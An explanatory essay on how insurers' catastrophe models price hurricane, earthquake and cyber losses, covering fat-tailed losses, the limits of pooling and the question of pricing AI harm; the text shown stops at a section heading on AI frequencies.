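# Can catastrophe models price irreversible or unbounded AI harm?

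## How catastrophe models price hurricanes and earthquakes

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that insurers use to estimate losses from rare disasters. It combines a catalogue of possible events with the yearly frequency of each and the loss each would cause to produce a distribution of yearly losses. Insurers use that distribution to set premiums and to decide how much capital to hold and how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy. Commercial models for hurricanes and earthquakes appeared in the late 1980s, and modellers have since built others for floods, wildfires, pandemics and terrorism.

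Insurers use catastrophe models because they must set prices for losses that may never have happened before. A motor insurer settles thousands of claims a year, so last year's average is a fair guide to next year's. But an insurer of beach houses may pay almost nothing for thirty years and then lose thirty years of premiums in one hurricane.

Harm from artificial intelligence raises the same problem in a harder form. The possible losses include a fault in one AI model that thousands of firms rely on, a pandemic engineered with AI's help and, at the extreme, human extinction. Insurers have no long history of such claims to average. A price would still be useful, since developers could use it to work out how much a precaution is worth. Whether catastrophe models can supply one depends on the conditions under which their figures are meaningful. Those conditions are easiest to see with hurricanes,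 where the method is strongest.

Averaging past claims does not work for pricing hurricanes and earthquakes. Karen Clark, who founded the first catastrophe modelling company a year later, explained why in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (1986). Disasters are rare, so there are few loss records, and those records become outdated as people move, building codes change and repairs get more expensive. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 caused losses of $364m, or $4.5bn in 1985 dollars, but some estimates put the losses from a repeat in 1985 at more than $30bn. By those estimates, correcting for inflation alone would have underestimated the loss by a factor of more than six, mostly because the property at risk in 1985 did not exist in 1906. Clark proposed simulating disasters thousands of times, with current buildings in their path.

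### One hurricane, four modules

A modern catastrophe model has four modules: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and financial terms. Older models had three. Rohatgi (2026) explains in *Catastrophe Modeling Insights*, a paper for the Society of Actuaries, that modellers made exposure a separate module once they could describe a portfolio building by building.

The hazard module simulates the storms. In Clark's model, each simulated year began with a random draw for the number of hurricanes to strike the United States, based on the record from 1900 to 1985, in which 26 of the 86 years had no landfall and 29 had exactly one. A second draw chose the place of landfall between Texas and Maine. Clark smoothed the historical counts along the coast so that a stretch storms had missed by luck did not get a probability of zero. Further draws set the air pressure at the storm's centre, the distance from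 the centre to the strongest winds, the forward speed and the angle of approach. Meteorologists set upper and lower bounds for each quantity, and the program redrew any value outside them. Standard formulas then gave the maximum wind speed, and the program moved the storm inland, weakening it hour by hour and calculating the wind in every postal area it crossed.

The exposure module is a database of the location, construction, age and insured value of each building in those places. Suppose the storm passes over a house insured for $207,500, the average in a set of Florida policies analyzed in the American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018).

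The vulnerability module uses a curve, often S-shaped, to convert wind speed into average damage as a share of the building's value. If the share is 20%, a house worth $207,500 suffers $41,500 of damage. Flying debris or poor roofing work can make damage differ between otherwise identical houses in the same wind, so the module also estimates a spread of outcomes around that average.

The last module, the financial module, applies the policy's terms. With a deductible of 2% of the insured value, the owner bears the first $4,150 of the loss and the insurer pays the remaining $37,350. In the American Academy of Actuaries' example, a 2% deductible removes 38% of insurers' expected hurricane wind losses across Florida, and 73% in inland Orange County, where most storms do only light damage.

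Adding up the losses on all the houses gives the storm's loss, and adding up the storms gives the year's. Clark simulated 2,000 years for a hypothetical insurer with $7.2bn of cover in force. The average year cost $9.0m. One year in a hundred cost more than $118m, thirteen times the average, and a large share of years cost nothing.

### Reading the output

Four invented events are enough to show what the standard figures mean. We assume that at most one of them happens in any year, so their rates can be added.

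| Loss | Yearly rate | Rate × loss | Chance that a year's loss reaches this size | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | 0.2% | $0.20bn | 0.2% | 500 years |
| $40bn | 0.8% | $0.32bn | 1.0% | 100 years |
| $10bn | 3% | $0.30bn | 4.0% | 25 years |
| $2bn | 10% | $0.20bn | 14.0% | about 7 years |

The fourth column is a running total of the rates, starting from the largest loss. Plotting it against loss size gives the exceedance-probability curve, which shows the chance that a year's loss reaches or passes each size. The return period is one divided by that chance, and it doesn't predict when a loss will occur. A loss with a 100-year return period has about a 26% chance of occurring at least once during a thirty-year mortgage.

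Multiplying each loss by its rate and adding the results gives the average annual loss:

AAL = Σ pᵢ × Lᵢ = 0.20 + 0.32 + 0.30 + 0.20 = $1.02bn

where pᵢ is the yearly rate of event i and Lᵢ its loss. The $2bn event, which comes about once a decade, adds exactly as much as the $100bn event that comes once in 500 years. No year ever costs $1.02bn. In 86% of years the loss is zero.

Insurers therefore look at the tail as well. The 100-year loss is $40bn, because the chance of losing at least that much is 1%. Tail value at risk is the average loss within the worst given share of years, here the worst 1%. That slice consists of 0.2 percentage points of years at $100bn and 0.8 points at $40bn:

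TVaR = (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40) / 1.0 = $52bn

Now add a fifth event, which happens once in 10,000 years and costs $10tn.

| | Four events | With the $10tn event |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $1.02bn | $2.02bn |
| 100-year loss | $40bn | $40bn |
| 500-year loss | $100bn | $100bn |
| Tail value at risk, worst 1% | $52bn | about $152bn |
| Standard deviation of yearly loss | about $6bn | about $100bn |

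Adding one event that is too rare to affect anyone's planning has doubled the average loss and nearly tripled the tail value at risk, but the 100-year loss has not changed. The 100-year loss marks where the worst 1% of years begins and doesn't measure how bad those years get, so a regulator who looked only at that figure would conclude that the two portfolios are equally risky.

The simulation can miss the new event. A run of 2,000 years, the length Clark used, has an 18% chance of containing it at least once. In a run of 10,000 years the chance is 63%, so two modellers with identical assumptions could easily report averages of $1.02bn and $2.02bn. Longer catalogues fix this, since the event should appear about ten times in 100,000 simulated years. But more simulation cannot show how often the event really happens. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the average annual loss is $11bn; if it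 is one in 100,000, the average is $1.1bn. A century of records without the event is compatible with all these rates. For some fat-tailed losses, the average is not even finite.

### From the average loss to a premium

The American Academy of Actuaries builds a premium from three parts: average annual loss, a risk load and an expense load. In Monroe County, which includes the Florida Keys, the hurricane wind premium for each $1,000 of building coverage is $56.81, made up of $13.82 for average annual loss, $27.65 for risk and $15.34 for expenses. That is $11,788 a year for a $207,500 house. The premium for the same house in Duval County, in northern Florida, would be $210.

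Expected loss is less than a quarter of the Monroe premium, and the risk load is twice the expected loss. For tornadoes, the same calculation gives a risk load of only half the expected loss, because tornado claims come steadily and in small clusters, while a single hurricane may use up decades of premium. To survive such a hurricane, an insurer has to hold capital that it will seldom use, and the investors who supply that capital expect a return. Slides from a Casualty Actuarial Society seminar (2012) give the risk load as the target return multiplied by the required capital.

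That leaves open how much capital to require, and in the four-event example the premium depends heavily on the choice. With a target return of 10% and expenses of 27% of the premium, the share the American Academy of Actuaries chose by judgment, an insurer that holds the 100-year loss as capital would charge (1.02 + 4.0) / 0.73, or $6.9bn, for all four events. Adding the $10tn event raises the premium to $8.2bn. If the insurer instead holds the tail value at risk, the same event raises the premium from $8.5bn to $23.5bn. Both rules are defensible for hurricanes, but the first barely responds to a civilisation-scale loss, and the second requires $152bn of capital, which would cover about 1.5% of that loss.

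Catastrophe bond prices give a rough check on these loads. Investors in these bonds lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Morton Lane and Olivier Mahul studied about 250 of the bonds for the World Bank and put the long-run market price at 2.69 times expected loss, according to StrategicRisk's *Market-based catastrophe risk price found to be 2.69 times the expected loss*. The figure is old and prices move with the market, but as in the Florida example, most of the price pays investors for bearing the risk.

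A limit, the most that a policy will pay, greatly reduces the largest event's effect on the average loss. Suppose insurers cap their payout at $50bn a year. Their average annual loss for the four events falls from $1.02bn to $0.92bn, since only the largest event exceeds the cap. The $10tn event now adds $5m, about half a percent. Even if the modeller has its rate wrong by a factor of ten, the average changes by no more than $45m. Limits let insurers sell cover against perils they understand poorly. The resulting price is sound for the cover sold, but the victims bear the remaining $9.95tn of harm.

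### Why the method suits storms and earthquakes

About a century of good records is not enough to measure a 250-year loss directly. But every recorded storm, including the weak ones and those that hit empty beaches, provides evidence about central pressure, size, speed and track, and the laws of physics determine the wind that those quantities produce together. Clark's 113 landfalling hurricanes were therefore enough to describe storms that nobody had seen. Churney and Ma (2012), writing for Clark's old company AIR, report that before 1992 its catalogue already held Florida hurricanes that would cost insurers more than $40bn. The costliest hurricane for insurers until then had been Hugo, at about $4bn.

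Physics also limits the size of hurricanes and earthquakes. A hurricane's central pressure can fall only so far, and a fault of a given length can produce an earthquake only so large. A storm also cannot destroy more property than stands in its path. Miami-Dade, Broward and Palm Beach counties hold about $1.2tn of residential and commercial property, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026). A Category 5 storm that struck Miami head-on would cost insurers somewhat over $200bn. Insurers can count the buildings beforehand, so they know roughly how large the loss could be.

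Finally, disasters in different parts of the world are close to independent. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) lets one measure what this is worth. Verisk, the modelling company that now owns AIR, gives these figures for insured losses:

| Region | Average annual loss | 100-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| North America | $124bn | $433bn |
| Europe | $24bn | $101bn |
| Asia | $10bn | $58bn |
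| Latin America | $7bn | $67bn |
| Oceania | $5bn | $35bn |
| Sum of the regions | $170bn | $694bn |
| World, modelled together | $171bn | $477bn |

The regional averages add up to the worldwide average, apart from rounding, but the 100-year losses do not, because a major Florida hurricane and a major European windstorm seldom happen in the same year. The 100-year losses of the four smaller regions total $261bn when each region stands alone, but add only $44bn when pooled with North America. A reinsurer with a worldwide book can therefore provide the same cover with much less capital than five regional insurers could, and can charge less for it. If one cause could strike all five regions in the same year, this saving would disappear and the worldwide 100-year loss would rise towards $694bn, the sum of the regional figures.

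### Where the figures have gone wrong

Hurricane Andrew, which came ashore south of Miami on 24 August 1992, established the reputation of catastrophe models. Most insurers were still working from their own recent claims, and the industry first guessed that the storm would cost a mid-single-digit number of billions of dollars. Within hours, AIR estimated $13bn. Clark recalled in Insurance Post that a Lloyd's underwriter scoffed at the figure, saying the storm had hit "a few mobile homes and an Air Force base". The final bill was $15.5bn, so AIR's estimate was about 16% too low, while the industry's guesses were too low by a factor of two or three. Between nine and sixteen insurers failed, depending on the source and the period counted, and Churney and Ma add that some thirty more lost a dangerous share of their equity. In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (1992), written that autumn,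 Clark insisted that Andrew was far from the worst that could happen and should have surprised nobody.

Modellers have had more than thirty years to study Hurricane Andrew and still disagree on what it would cost today. Insurance Journal reports that, for the same storm on the same track, RMS and Verisk each estimate about $100bn of insured losses, while Karen Clark & Company, Clark's later firm, estimates $70bn. The track and winds are known and the estimates don't depend on how often such storms occur, so the $30bn gap comes from assumptions about buildings, damage curves and repair costs.

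The spread between models widens once frequencies are included. Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm (2026), in *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models*, cite Weinkle and Pielke's comparison of five hurricane models that Florida's regulators had reviewed. For the 100-year hurricane, the models' combined 95% range ran from $33bn to $192bn. Dusseau and colleagues compared seven flood models. The three that the federal flood insurance programme uses gave an average yearly loss of $1.80 per $1,000 of cover, against $1.74 in the programme's adjusted claims since 1978. The match is close but depends on the years chosen. For 2000 to 2024, which includes Hurricane Katrina, the claims rate is $2.37. The comparison also tests only the average, and a model can get the average right and still be wrong about the tail. Among the models for Florida, one vendor's flood losses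 were about a thirteenth of the others'.

*Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (Heitfield, 2026) examines why hurricane models built on the same data differ so much. It could draw on unusually good material because a state commission, set up after Hurricane Andrew, requires vendors to disclose their methods. All seven approved models start from the same government storm record, which goes back to the 1850s. They differ in which old storms they discount and in their assumptions about how wind behaves over local terrain, how much a given gust damages a given roof and how prices rise after a disaster. In 2021 the standard deviation of the seven loss estimates for a typical postal area was about 31% of their mean.

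Heitfield then found that homeowners paid higher premiums where the models diverged more, holding constant expected loss, house prices and several other factors. A 10% reduction in the divergence would have saved a typical homeowner $50 to $90 in 2021. Insurers may dislike ambiguity and charge for it, or they may submit to the regulator whichever approved model justifies the highest rate. Heitfield's data cannot separate the two explanations, but under either one, uncertainty about a risk raises premiums even when the expected loss is the same.

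Loss estimates can also change sharply when vendors revise their models. Clark complained to PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that a single RMS revision had raised estimated losses for the mid-Atlantic states by 150%, and faulted the models for giving point estimates of the largest probable losses instead of ranges.

Verisk's estimate of the worldwide average annual insured loss nearly doubled in five years, from $87bn in its 2021 report to $171bn in its 2026 report. Insured property in the modelled countries grew by about 7% a year over that period, which would account for a rise to roughly $122bn. The rest comes from other changes, including revised models, wider coverage and a new treatment of repair costs, so a good part of the increase is a change in the estimate of a risk that already existed.

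Actual losses have been lower than Verisk's modelled average. Verisk (2026) puts the insured cost of natural catastrophes in 2025 at roughly $107bn, and the highest industry estimate cited in its press release (2026) is $129bn. One quiet year proves little, since most years fall below the average and a few are far above it. The ten-year average of $134bn, adjusted for inflation and growth in property, is also 22% below the modelled average, but this doesn't refute the model. In the four-event example, about three decades in four would show an average below the true one. Worldwide losses are less skewed than in that example, because severe thunderstorms make up 40% of Verisk's modelled average and happen every year, so a decade of them should be informative. The 22% shortfall could mean that the model is sound and the decade was lucky, or that the model's estimates are somewhat high, and the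 record is too short to tell which.

Thunderstorm losses also depend heavily on factors outside the physics of the storm. *Beyond the storm* (Snape, 2026) reports that Steve Bowen, chief science officer of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, attributes 80% to 90% of the long-term rise in American thunderstorm losses to building costs, labour shortages, supply chains and litigation. Catastrophe models have handled these influences poorly, and wind-speed records don't capture them.

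### What the method takes for granted

The whole procedure rests on five conditions. Hurricanes meet them well enough for trade, though none of them perfectly.

The modeller must know what kinds of event can happen, because a peril missing from the catalogue adds nothing to the average annual loss, however dangerous it is. Verisk's models cover the perils and regions behind 94% of the world's insured catastrophe losses from 2016 to 2025, leaving 6% outside them. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society list "It was not in the model" as an excuse for ignoring a risk, and cite the floods in Thailand as a case that reinsurers had not always priced.

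Catastrophe models also need event frequencies that are stable enough to estimate. Clark's model assumed that probability distributions do not change over time. Climate change has weakened that assumption, so modellers now adjust the historical record to present sea temperatures. They can do this because hurricanes recur and each season adds evidence. An event that can happen only once, such as human extinction, has no observable frequency.

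To be priced, losses must have a ceiling, either physical or contractual. Property damage from a storm can't exceed the value of the property in its path, and where there is no physical ceiling, a policy limit caps what the insurer pays.

Pooling requires that losses do not all happen together. Even hurricanes partly violate this condition locally, because thousands of owners need roofers in the same month, which drives up prices. Verisk calculates that such price surges would raise the cost of a 100-year hurricane in the United States by 23%. Pooling still works because the surges are local, so a storm in Florida does not raise the price of roofers in Lyon.

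The average annual loss counts every claim in full, so a premium based on it also assumes that the insurer can pay them all. That premium is too high for a policy whose insurer would fail in the years with the largest losses. After Hurricane Andrew, insolvent insurers left nearly 25,000 Florida claims worth $500m unpaid (PropertyCasualty360, 2007).

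## Cyberattacks and software failures

Cyber insurance pays firms for the costs of hacking, data theft and computer failure. *Behind the Firewall* (2024), a study by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, puts the worldwide premium at $16.6bn a year. Modellers have applied catastrophe models to this market since the mid-2010s, although cyber losses are much harder to model than hurricane losses. The record of large events is short, and attackers adapt to defences, as hurricanes do not. A flaw that many hackers used last year may be useless once firms have repaired it. Cyber losses are also not confined by geography. An insurer can cover buildings in both Japan and California knowing that one earthquake cannot damage both, as RMS's *Managing Cyber Insurance Accumulation Risk* (2020) points out, but two firms on different continents may run the same software, so a single attack or failure could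 affect both.

### Building a cyber event

A cyber catalogue, like a hurricane catalogue, is a list of invented events with yearly rates. An early American study by Guy Carpenter and the modelling company CyberCube used 23 families of events, according to Carrier Management (2019). These include mass data theft, cloud outages and worldwide ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

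Each event has four parts, as the NotPetya malware attack of June 2017 illustrates. The threat actor was Russian military intelligence, according to the American and British governments. The technique was a back door hidden in a software update, followed by malware that spread automatically between Windows computers. The shared point of failure was M.E.Doc, a tax program used by many firms operating in Ukraine. The impact was the permanent loss of data on every infected machine, which stopped factories, ports and offices for days or weeks. A modeller assigns a rate to the actor and technique together, uses the shared point of failure to work out which insured firms are hit, and converts the impact into a financial loss for each firm.

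A cyber catastrophe model replaces the hurricane's wind field with a list of which firms depend on which services. Suppose an insurer covers 20,000 firms, and 6,000 of them rent computing from the same cloud provider. An outage in one of the provider's regions stops 2,000 of these firms for three days, and each loses $40,000 a day. The policies pay nothing for the first twelve hours, so each firm collects $100,000 and the event costs the insurer $200m. At a rate of 2% a year, it adds $4m to the insurer's average annual loss.

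If the fault is instead in the provider's login system, which serves every region, and the repair takes three weeks, all 6,000 firms claim $820,000 each. The event then costs $4.9bn, nearly 25 times as much. Modellers cannot estimate from the claims record how likely this version is. That likelihood matters because, in the 2019 study, lost business made up 92% of the insured cost of a long outage at a major cloud provider.

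Modellers fill the gap with judgement. CyberCube studies near misses and asks how much worse each could have been. In 2025 it and the reinsurer Munich Re surveyed 93 security professionals on the likely scale of malware and cloud outages, and both companies fed the answers into their models, according to TechIntelPro's *CyberCube and Munich Re 2025 Systemic Cyber Risks Report Summary* (2025). Well-informed experts can still share a blind spot, and modellers can't check the experts' answers against regular small cloud failures the way they check a hurricane model against ordinary storms.

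### NotPetya, CrowdStrike and PHP2Shell

NotPetya remains the main reference point. The White House put its cost at $10bn, and Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, adopted that figure after comparing public estimates for 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998. Other estimates run from $3bn to $57bn, but both extremes come from one RAND study, which Johansmeyer rejects as an outlier. Guidewire's *2025 US Cyber Industry Exposure Database and Loss Curve* (2025) reports that the attack hit only about 2,300 businesses, so a $10bn total implies an average loss of more than $4m. The drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4bn.

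Property Claim Services, which compiles industry loss figures, estimated the insured loss at roughly $3bn. Most of it fell on silent cover, meaning property policies that neither named nor excluded cyberattacks and so might have to pay for them. Insurers had collected almost no premium for that risk, and a model of their cyber policies would have missed most of the insured loss.

NotPetya, the worst cyberattack of the past fifteen years, cost about $13bn, adjusted for inflation. If insurers had covered all of it, their loss would be smaller than CyberCube's 1-in-50-year loss for 2024 but larger than the 1-in-50-year losses from two rival models. Whether an attack of that size counts as fairly ordinary or rare therefore depends on the vendor.

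The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 involved no attacker. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CyberCube estimated the insured loss at $400m to $1.5bn, or 3% to 10% of the year's cyber premiums, and put the frequency of a loss this large at once every two to six years. At that rate, twenty years should bring between three and ten such losses, but CyberCube also thought this might be the largest single loss in the twenty years that policies have explicitly covered cyber risk. The market was far smaller for most of that period, which explains part of the gap. The rest may be luck, or CyberCube's model may overestimate how often medium-sized events occur.

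A Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026 had a similar result. Willard (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*, reports estimated losses of $100m to $1bn. Both failures affected a very large number of firms, but losses stayed low because most firms were working again within days.

PHP2Shell is too recent for a comparison in dollars. It consists of two flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October 2026. Jones (2026) reports in *Insurance industry fears potential impacts from PHP2Shell* that the rating agency AM Best called it the kind of systemic event that had "long worried cyber insurers". Attackers made millions of attempts, but insurers had received few claims by 4 November.

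In *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton, 2026), Tiago Henriques of the cyber insurer Coalition explains the delay in claims. Crashing a vulnerable server takes an afternoon, but taking control of one can take weeks or months. Vulnerable servers run dozens of different versions of PHP, and an attack tuned to one version fails on the next. Claims also come weeks after the break-in, following a ransom demand or theft. Coalition sells protection against such flaws, so it has an incentive to predict heavy losses. But CyberCube and Moody's also expect losses to come slowly across many victims, and none of the three expects a single catastrophe.

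A catalogue entry that assumed a flaw in 70% of websites would cause losses at all of them simultaneously would have overstated the accumulation, the many insured losses that one cause produces at once. Differences among the servers helped limit simultaneous losses, as distance between properties does for hurricanes.

### How far the vendors disagree

Guy Carpenter ran the three longest-established vendor models on the same picture of the world's cyber policies:

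| 2024, insured losses | CyberCube | Cyence | Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-50-year loss, worldwide | $24.9bn | $9.3bn | $6.7bn |
| 1-in-200-year loss, worldwide | $45.6bn | $24.1bn | $20.1bn |
| Sum of four regional 1-in-200-year losses | $46.8bn | $24.1bn | $23.2bn |
| Worldwide loss as a share of that sum | 97% | 100% | 87% |

Estimates of the 1-in-200-year loss range from 120% to 277% of a year's premiums, so the highest is 2.3 times the lowest. A year earlier they ranged from $15.6bn to $33.4bn (Carrier Management, 2023), so the models had not drawn closer. Guy Carpenter attributes the disagreement to the lack of catastrophic claims, which forces vendors to rely on expert opinion. A study by the insurance federation ICMIF found that a firm's revenue drives more of the disagreement than any other factor, especially in the tail. Industry and country matter less there because the worst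 events affect almost everyone.

The last two rows of the table measure how much geographic spread reduces losses. For natural disasters, Verisk's worldwide 100-year loss is 69% of the sum of its regional 100-year losses. In two of the three cyber models, spreading policies around the world brings almost no such reduction. North America makes up about the same share of the regional sum for CyberCube as for Verisk, so one dominant region does not explain the difference. CyberCube added regional differences in cloud outages to its model in July 2025, which may lower its worldwide loss as a share of the regional sum.

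A newer curve from Guy Carpenter and Guidewire, which owns Cyence, covers only the American market. In the 1-in-100-year case, insurers pay out 174% of premiums. Of that, 69 points come from ordinary claims in a bad year and 105 from one event costing $9.9bn.

We can't tell from the historical record which vendor is right. Johansmeyer finds that no cyber event since 2009 has reached the average of the 24, $14.8bn in 2025 money, and concludes that devastating attacks are less likely than people fear. But even if CyberCube, the most pessimistic vendor, is right that a $24.9bn year has a 2% chance, there would still be a 72% chance of going sixteen years without one.

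### The tail index, and averages that never settle

The vendors' curves also differ in how fast they fall, which affects the average more than any single point on them. For a fat tail, the chance that a loss X exceeds a size x shrinks like a power of x:

P(X > x) ≈ C × x^(−α)

where C is a constant and α is the tail index. With α = 2, a loss ten times larger is a hundred times rarer. With α = 1 it is ten times rarer, so losses between $1bn and $10bn add as much to the average as losses between $10bn and $100bn, and so does every further band. If nothing caps the loss, the bands go on for ever and the average is infinite. Below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

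An insurer that doesn't know this will still compute an average from its claims, and the figure will look normal. It will also keep rising. Suppose every loss is at least $1m. In n independent losses, the largest is typically about $1m × n^(1/α):

| Number of losses | Largest loss, α = 0.7 | Its share of the average | Largest loss, α = 1.5 | Its share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $27m | $2.7m | $4.6m | $0.46m |
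| 100 | $720m | $7.2m | $22m | $0.22m |
| 1,000 | $19bn | $19m | $100m | $0.10m |
| 10,000 | $518bn | $52m | $464m | $0.05m |

With α = 1.5, the largest loss has less effect on the average as data accumulate, and the average converges on its true value of $3m. With α = 0.7, ten times as much data makes the average about 2.7 times as large, because one new loss outweighs all the old ones. More data does not improve the estimate, since there is no finite mean for it to approach.

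*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found an index of this kind, with α at 0.7 ± 0.1, in nearly a thousand thefts and losses of personal data between 2000 and 2008. A later paper by Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016) estimated that the index for breaches of more than 50,000 records fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 by 2015. By contrast, *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found that a lognormal curve, which has a long tail but always a finite average, described a decade of American breaches well. It also found no growth in the size of the typical breach.

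All three studies measured breaches in records, but insurers pay in dollars. If cost rises more slowly than the number of records, the tail in dollars is thinner. For example, if a breach of ten times as many records costs only four times as much, a tail index of 0.7 in records becomes about 1.2 in dollars, and the average loss is finite. Martin Eling and Jan Wirfs avoided this conversion in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (2019) by using 1,579 cyber losses in dollars from a database of operational losses. They fitted everyday and extreme losses separately, and their estimates of the extremes vary with a firm's country, industry and size.

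Two rough calculations from the published dollar figures disagree on whether the average loss is finite. The standard estimator (Hill's) divides the number of losses above a threshold by the sum of the logarithms of each loss's ratio to that threshold. Applied to all 24 of Johansmeyer's inflation-adjusted losses, with the $800m cut-off used to select them, it gives an α of about 0.5, which implies an infinite average. Applied to the nine events larger than NotPetya, it gives about 1.3, which implies a finite average, but the margin of error runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.1. The estimates also rely heavily on one old consultancy, Mi2g, whose critics accused it of spreading alarm.

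Claims data also leave the size of the largest cyber losses uncertain. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a study of 69,683 claims. Among large enterprises, half the claims exceeded about $283,000 and 2.5% exceeded $22m. A power law through those two points has an index of 0.69 and no finite average, while a lognormal curve through them has an average of $3.3m. The 1-in-10,000 claim is $67bn on the power law and $1.1bn on the lognormal. Policy limits have already capped these claims, so the data cannot show which curve is right for the largest losses.

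The vendors have in effect chosen a tail index above 1. The ratio between each model's 1-in-50-year and 1-in-200-year losses implies an index of about 2.3 for CyberCube, 1.5 for Cyence and 1.3 for Moody's. A higher index means a thinner tail, so CyberCube has the thinnest tail even though its 1-in-200-year loss is the largest. Extending each curve to a 1-in-10,000-year loss reverses the order, with Moody's at about $440bn and CyberCube at about $250bn. Nobody has evidence about losses that rare, and a buyer who chose CyberCube as the most cautious model at 1 in 200 years would have the least cautious one at 1 in 10,000.

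### When pooling makes things worse

Insurance pooling works because independent losses average out, but they don't when the tail index α is below 1. Suppose two insurers each face one independent loss a year of at least $1m, with α equal to 0.5. The chance that such a loss exceeds x is the square root of $1m/x, so each insurer has a 100-year loss of $10bn. If they split both losses equally, the exact formula for the sum of two such losses gives each a 100-year loss of $20bn, which doubles the capital each insurer needs.

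When two insurers share their losses equally, each covers half of every loss but is exposed to twice as many losses. A loss must then be twice as large to cost an insurer the same amount. With a tail index of 0.5, a loss twice as large is only 1.4 times rarer, so sharing makes each insurer about 1.4 times as likely to suffer a loss of that cost. At an index of exactly 1 the two effects cancel in the far tail, and above 1 sharing helps.

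Johanna Nešlehová, Paul Embrechts and Valérie Chavez-Demoulin examined infinite-mean models of bank losses in *Infinite mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (2006). Operational risk covers losses from fraud, system failure and similar events, including cyber losses. They discussed Marco Moscadelli's analysis of about 47,000 losses from 89 banks, which had found infinite-mean tails in six of eight business lines. With such tails, the capital required for a whole bank can exceed the sum of the capital required for its parts. They also warned that a few losses from a different source can falsely produce an infinite-mean estimate.

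Yuyu Chen, Paul Embrechts and Ruodu Wang later proved a stronger result in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2024). For independent Pareto losses (a pure power law) with an infinite mean, a diversified portfolio is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given threshold. Any insurer that prefers smaller losses will therefore prefer to stay undiversified, whatever its attitude to risk.

Infinite-mean theorems do not make cyber insurance impossible, because real policies have limits, and pooling eventually works when losses are capped. An insurer that promises at most $10m per firm has a finite average loss, however fat the tail of the underlying damage, though that average depends heavily on the limit.

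Even when losses have a ceiling, diversification may need a very large pool to work. Rustam Ibragimov and Johan Walden showed in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* (2007) that losses with a ceiling behave like unbounded ones when the ceiling is high compared with the number of risks in the pool. Ibragimov, Dwight Jaffee and Walden modelled an insurance market with this problem in *Nondiversification Traps in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* (2009). Insurers in the model have limited liability, so their owners can lose only their capital. Taking on a few fat-tailed risks raises an insurer's chance of ruin, and only a very large pool brings it back down. If the pool must be larger than one insurer can build, each stays out unless enough others join, and the market can remain empty even though the insurers together have the capacity to fill it. Some central body would then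 have to coordinate them.

Policy limits also don't stop losses from accumulating across policies. Ten thousand policies with a $5m limit can cost $50bn if one event triggers them all. Theorems about pooling mostly assume that losses are independent, which favors pooling. For cyber insurers, the correlation between losses may be a more practical worry than the tail index of each one.

### Limits, exclusions and bonds

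Insurers responded to both problems mainly by covering less. After the ransomware losses of 2019 and 2020, they raised prices steeply in 2021 and 2022. Guy Carpenter expects underwriters to keep setting lower limits on particular kinds of loss, making customers bear more of each claim, and monitoring total limits more closely. Chubb gives some customers 45 days to fix a published software flaw before the terms of their cover worsen.

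War exclusions took longer to update, because the old ones failed. Merck's property insurers refused to pay for NotPetya, arguing that it was an act of war by Russia. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that the exclusion, written for armed conflict, did not apply. By then Lloyd's of London had told its members to exclude from stand-alone cyber policies any losses from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Under the new wording, insurers no longer pay for some of the largest events in the catalogue, but victims still bear the losses. Applying the exclusion also requires establishing who carried out an attack, which can take months or years.

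Some insurers restrict cover for any widespread event, whoever causes it. CyberCube calculated that the strictest of these wordings would cut the US 1-in-100-year insured loss by 55% to 65%, according to Insurance Insider US. Policy wording can therefore change the insured loss about as much as the choice of model vendor. A modest insured loss may also be a poor guide to the total damage.

Insurers and reinsurers can pass the remaining accumulation risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Beazley sold the first cyber bonds privately in 2023, and AXIS, Chubb, Beazley and Swiss Re followed late that year with bonds for a wider group of institutional investors, according to a Geneva Association table. Artemis reports that $1.235bn of these more widely traded bonds were outstanding at the end of 2025, up from $785m a year earlier. That amount would cover 3% to 6% of the vendors' estimates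 of a 1-in-200-year loss.

One slice of a Beazley bond shows how investors price the risk. As first marketed, it covered part of Beazley's losses between $500m and $600m. Artemis reported a modelled 2.33% chance a year of losses reaching $500m and an expected loss of 2.05%. An event that reaches the slice therefore wipes out 88% of it on average. A tail index of about 1.4 would produce that ratio, close to what the Cyence and Moody's curves imply. The price guidance of 10.75% to 11.75% was about 5.5 times the expected loss, compared with a long-run average of 2.69 times for catastrophe bonds. Investors were evidently charging for doubts about the model as well as for the modelled risk. The complete bond later sold at a noticeably lower multiple than Beazley's earlier deals, so those doubts were shrinking at the end of 2025.

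Evans (2026) reports in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* that no new bond of this widely traded kind appeared in 2026 up to 7 September. Evans attributes the gap to the wider insurance market, where cyber premium rates were falling and ordinary reinsurance was plentiful, so insurers had less need for investors.

### What AI changes in the frequencies

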